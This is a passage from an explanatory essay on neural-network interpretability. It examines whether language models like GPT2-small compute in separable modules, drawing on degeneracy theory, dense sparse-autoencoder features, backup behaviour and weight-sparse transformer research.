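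Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole modules. If two modules exchange nothing, free directions in one cannot block those in the other, so their degrees of freedom add up. Each value passed from one module to the other removes some of that freedom, as in the reasoning behind the logarithmic edge weights. Other things being equal, networks with weakly connected modules therefore have a lower effective parameter count, and training should favour them.

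### Where the argument could fail

The claim that training favours degeneracy comes from a theory of Bayesian learners. Such a learner starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings. After n data points, it has multiplied the weight of each setting by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss. Most of the weight ends up on large regions of low loss. Applying the theory to gradient descent assumes that gradient descent is approximately Bayesian. The theory also describes the limit of infinite data, in which only exact minima of the loss matter, whereas language model training usually stops before reaching one.

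Bushnaq and colleagues adapt the theory by comparing each parameter setting's outputs with those of the trained network, which makes the trained network a minimum by definition, and by keeping ε above zero. They describe the choice of ε as an open problem.

Even if the theory holds, the preference for degeneracy may be small. In the version of the Bayesian information criterion that goes with it, the learner prefers the solution with the lower value of

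nL + λ ln n,

where λ is half the effective parameter count. Suppose a modular solution has two million fewer effective parameters than a non-modular one, so that λ is lower by one million. With a billion data points, this advantage is worth 1,000,000 × 20.7 / 1,000,000,000, or about 0.02 in loss per data point. If the non-modular solution predicts better by more than that, it wins. With ten billion data points, a difference of about 0.002 is enough. Degeneracy would therefore mostly decide between solutions that perform almost equally well.

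Bushnaq and colleagues also leave some free directions out of their argument, because they count those inside each module while holding the weights between modules fixed. They acknowledge that changing those weights could add free directions, and that a non-modular network might have more of these extra directions, although they know of no compelling reason why it should.

One of their own sources of degeneracy shows how this could happen. A group of s ReLU neurons that always switch on and off together contributes up to s² free directions. Two modules with ten such neurons each would together contribute up to 200, but if all 20 neurons switched together, they would contribute up to 400. However, the two modules can switch independently and the merged group can't, so the networks may not be able to compute the same things. The argument compares networks that differ only in modularity, and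 such pairs may be rare.

The tasks that language models learn may also have no modular solutions with low loss, which Bushnaq and colleagues list as one way the argument could fail.

Ordinary training doesn't directly reward separate connections either. A common training penalty, weight decay, grows with the sum of the squared weights. In the two-neuron network from the beginning, the squared weights add up to 10 both before and after the 45-degree rotation, so weight decay doesn't favour the separate form. Some biologists think a main reason evolved networks are modular is that connections use resources, but weight decay only removes connections that do nothing useful.

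### Three meanings of "dense"

People who call a network densely interdependent may mean that every part affects every other part a little, or that a few hubs connect parts that would otherwise be separate. They may also mean that the network doesn't divide into parts at any level of description, whether neurons, rotated directions, sparse features or pieces of the weights. A dense graph is compatible with all three claims.

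Weak effects can matter a lot when there are many of them. Suppose a direction in the next layer receives contributions of size 1 from five directions and of size 0.05 from each of the other 763. If the contributions are uncorrelated, the strong ones add up to √5, or about 2.2, and the weak ones to √763 × 0.05, or about 1.4. A network like this can have clear groups among its strong edges, but none of the groups would work accurately alone.

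A small number of hubs could produce the edge counts measured in GPT2-small. Eight separate groups of 96 directions use 12.5% of the possible edges between two layers. If 66 of the 768 directions in the first layer also connected to every direction in the next, the share would rise to 20%, the upper end of the measured range. If these hubs were spread evenly over the groups, they would reduce Q from 0.875 to about 0.5, using the formula for two layers and equal weights. If hub edges were ten times as heavy as the others, Q would be about 0.1, and the network could look almost undivided despite its eight clear groups.

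The claim that no division exists is much harder to establish, because it covers every possible basis and dictionary. A failed search with one method makes the claim slightly more likely at best. Whether the claim holds also depends on how much error one accepts. If a division has to reproduce the network's behaviour exactly, almost any weak connection between its parts rules it out.

### Signals that most computations use

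The best evidence for hubs comes from signals that are useful nearly everywhere. In Bushnaq and colleagues' graph of GPT2-small, the first two position directions connected to most of an attention layer's outputs, and the variance node in layer normalisation connected to nearly everything.

The variance node reflects a real dependence, but an untrained GPT-2 would have it too, so it doesn't show that training produced a dense computation.

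The position signal is also real, but the graph may exaggerate some of its connections. The first position direction mainly marks the first token, whose activation is unusually large. Layer normalisation treats each position separately, so this direction's strong edge to the variance node could come almost entirely from one token in every 1,024. The edge weight is a root mean square, so an effect 32 times the usual size on that token alone counts as much as an effect of the usual size on all 1,024. This objection is weaker across attention layers, because later tokens can read from the first one.

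Sparse autoencoders provide separate evidence. Their training favors features that are active on few tokens, but some features are active on 10% to 50% of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) tested whether these dense features come from the autoencoder or from the language model. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, set the model's activations to zero in the subspace spanned by the autoencoder's dense features, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new one learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. Results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The density therefore seems to come from the model.

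There are fewer dense directions than dense features. A feature's activity cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two opposite features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a nearly opposite partner. In the model's final layer, 21 dense features, 20% of the total there, promoted next tokens with a particular first letter. This implies that the layer had about 105 dense features, more than the middle layers had.

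Some of these features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others seem to control how confident the model is. They write along directions that have little direct effect on the choice of the next token but lengthen the activation vector, so normalisation shrinks everything else. If two candidate words have scores of 3 and 1, the model gives the better one 88% of the probability between them. If a longer vector halves both scores, that share falls to 73%. Sun and colleagues tested this mechanism by removing one pair of such features. The predictions became more confident, but the effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor fixed. A single direction can therefore influence every output through the same route as LIB's variance node.

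A third group of features has no fixed meaning. A pair of opposite features might track whether the topic is healthcare or a press conference in one text, and separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one member of a pair and had a language model judge which of the two topics the continuation matched. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the best pairs when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. If the model being studied uses these directions as registers for the current text's topic, each would connect to different computations in different texts. It would then be a hub in a graph pooled over all texts, even if it linked only a few parts in any one of them.

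Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. The dense features may also span the right subspace without matching the axes that the model uses. They measured how often features are active and did not count their connections, so a feature active on half of all tokens could still affect only one other feature. Their results support the claim about hubs but don't show that the rest of the network would separate into modules if the hubs were removed.

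### Backup behaviour

Parts of a network can also depend on each other in ways that appear only when one of them fails. In true backup behaviour, a part changes what it does when another part is missing. The redundancy among the six neurons for "an" in Llama 3.1 8B, however, may mean only that several neurons do the same job in parallel.

A small example shows how the two kinds of measurement can disagree about backup behaviour. Let a be a signal that normally equals 2, and let a backup unit compute

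b = relu(1 − a).

In normal use b is zero and small changes in a don't affect it, so the derivative of b with respect to a is zero and a graph based on derivatives shows no edge from a to b. But b does depend on a, because if we set a to zero, b becomes 1 and can take over part of a's job.

Backup behaviour is a poor explanation for LIB's dense graphs because it would remove edges from a graph of normal operation instead of adding them. It would also let a network tolerate more deletions, so fewer edges would count as necessary in an ablation test than actually do useful work. But it can create apparent interdependence in experiments that delete whole parts, because the remaining parts then behave in ways they never do normally. Backup behaviour is some evidence that parts depend on each other, but it doesn't show that they cannot be divided into groups, since the backup for a part may belong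 to the same module.

GPT2-small needed tens of thousands of edges per attention or MLP layer, which is relevant to weak coupling. Removing the smallest 80% to 95% of edges together raised the loss by 0.1, so their combined effect is limited. The remaining edges could still be numerous because the axes were poorly chosen, the ranking of edges had errors, or the count pooled inputs that use different connections, as discussed in the previous sections. Some weak edges may also be noise. In the tiny transformer where Turner and colleagues measured every virtual weight, only about half of the weights were even slightly helpful.

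### Training language models with few connections

If dense interactions are necessary, a network forced to do without them should perform worse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the number kept until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

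They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that froze as many nodes as possible at their average activation while keeping the task loss at 0.15. Each nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counted as an edge. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

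The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. These neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges, so 32 lead to parts of the network that the task doesn't need. The circuit for counting nested brackets is more entangled. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and other components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

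Small circuits are therefore weak evidence of modules, because most of their connections lead outside the circuit, while a module's should be mostly internal. Those outside edges might belong to a larger module, such as one that handles strings in general, but the researchers looked for circuits task by task and did not divide the whole network into groups. In a few cases they also merged nodes that seemed redundant, after deciding that the redundancy was probably harmless.

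When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge.

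A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. In weight-sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role of their own, unlike in the dense models tested, which included Pythia-70M. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Individual weights can therefore be interpretable even if a network's circuits overlap heavily.

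### What the price of sparsity implies

Part of the performance gap between sparse and dense networks comes from the training method, so the gap does not by itself show that dense networks need dense interactions. Gao and colleagues report that their procedure leaves many neurons permanently inactive and probably explores the possible patterns of connections inefficiently. Computers also handle scattered nonzero weights less efficiently than full matrices, which slows sparse networks regardless of what they compute.

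Another explanation is that a dense network may pack many separate computations into the same weights, as the constructions for superposition do. A sparse network of the same total size would have room for fewer of them and would predict worse, even if each computation were simple. When Gao and colleagues made the models larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, so that the same number of connections had more possible positions, predictions improved and circuits shrank. This favours the packing explanation, because the extra room would probably not have made the circuits simpler if the tasks had needed densely interdependent computation.

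Two experiments suggest that dense models may use the same methods as sparse ones. The sparse model counts nested brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. The researchers also trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model. Changing one channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark steeply raised the probability that the dense model would choose the other type. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call this work preliminary.

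These results make it less likely that dense networks have no division at any level, at least for simple tasks in small models. But Gao and colleagues found some concepts spread over several nodes, especially in complex tasks, and suggest that a little superposition may be inherently useful. They also acknowledge the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

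Worse performance matters for the degeneracy argument whatever its cause. If modular solutions of a given size predict noticeably worse than entangled ones, training will produce the entangled ones, because a small preference for degeneracy cannot make up the difference. The argument's missing premise, that low-loss modular solutions exist, would then fail in ordinary networks. The evidence for this is indirect, because Gao and colleagues trained for sparsity, not modularity.

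Removing connections doesn't always hurt performance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a penalty on attention connections. The models kept their original loss with about 0.4% of these connections, and the circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges between attention heads and MLPs. The edges in LIB's graphs connect directions instead, so the 0.4% is not comparable with the 5% to 20% in GPT2-small. The extra training also changed the models, so the original ones may have used the connections that disappeared. But the result shows that much of the density in attention was unnecessary for the models' performance.

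### Density and model size

If the computation is densely interdependent, better axes, a better score and a larger dictionary of features should all fail to reveal groups in GPT2-small. Interaction density should also change consistently with model size, although the direction isn't obvious, because larger models have more room to keep computations apart but also learn more things that may need combining.

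Any comparison of density between models depends on how we measure it. Suppose two models each need 10% of their edges between neighbouring layers. Each direction would have about 6 inputs in a model with 64 directions per layer, like TinyStories-1M, and about 77 in a model with 768, like GPT2-small. The share of edges is the same, but the larger model has twelve times as many inputs per direction. If each direction depended on a fixed number of others, the share should fall as models get wider.

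There is little published evidence on the effect of model size. LIB improved on PCA more consistently in TinyStories-1M than in GPT2-small, but the larger model also learned from much more varied text, and sampling noise probably affected its axes more. Either difference could make GPT2-small's computation look more densely interdependent.

Gao and colleagues varied size more carefully and found that larger models had simpler circuits at the same level of performance. However, they enlarged the models by adding weights that stayed at zero, which ordinary training does not do. The difficulties beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights could mean that more capable models need more entangled computation, or only that the training method stops working well at that scale.
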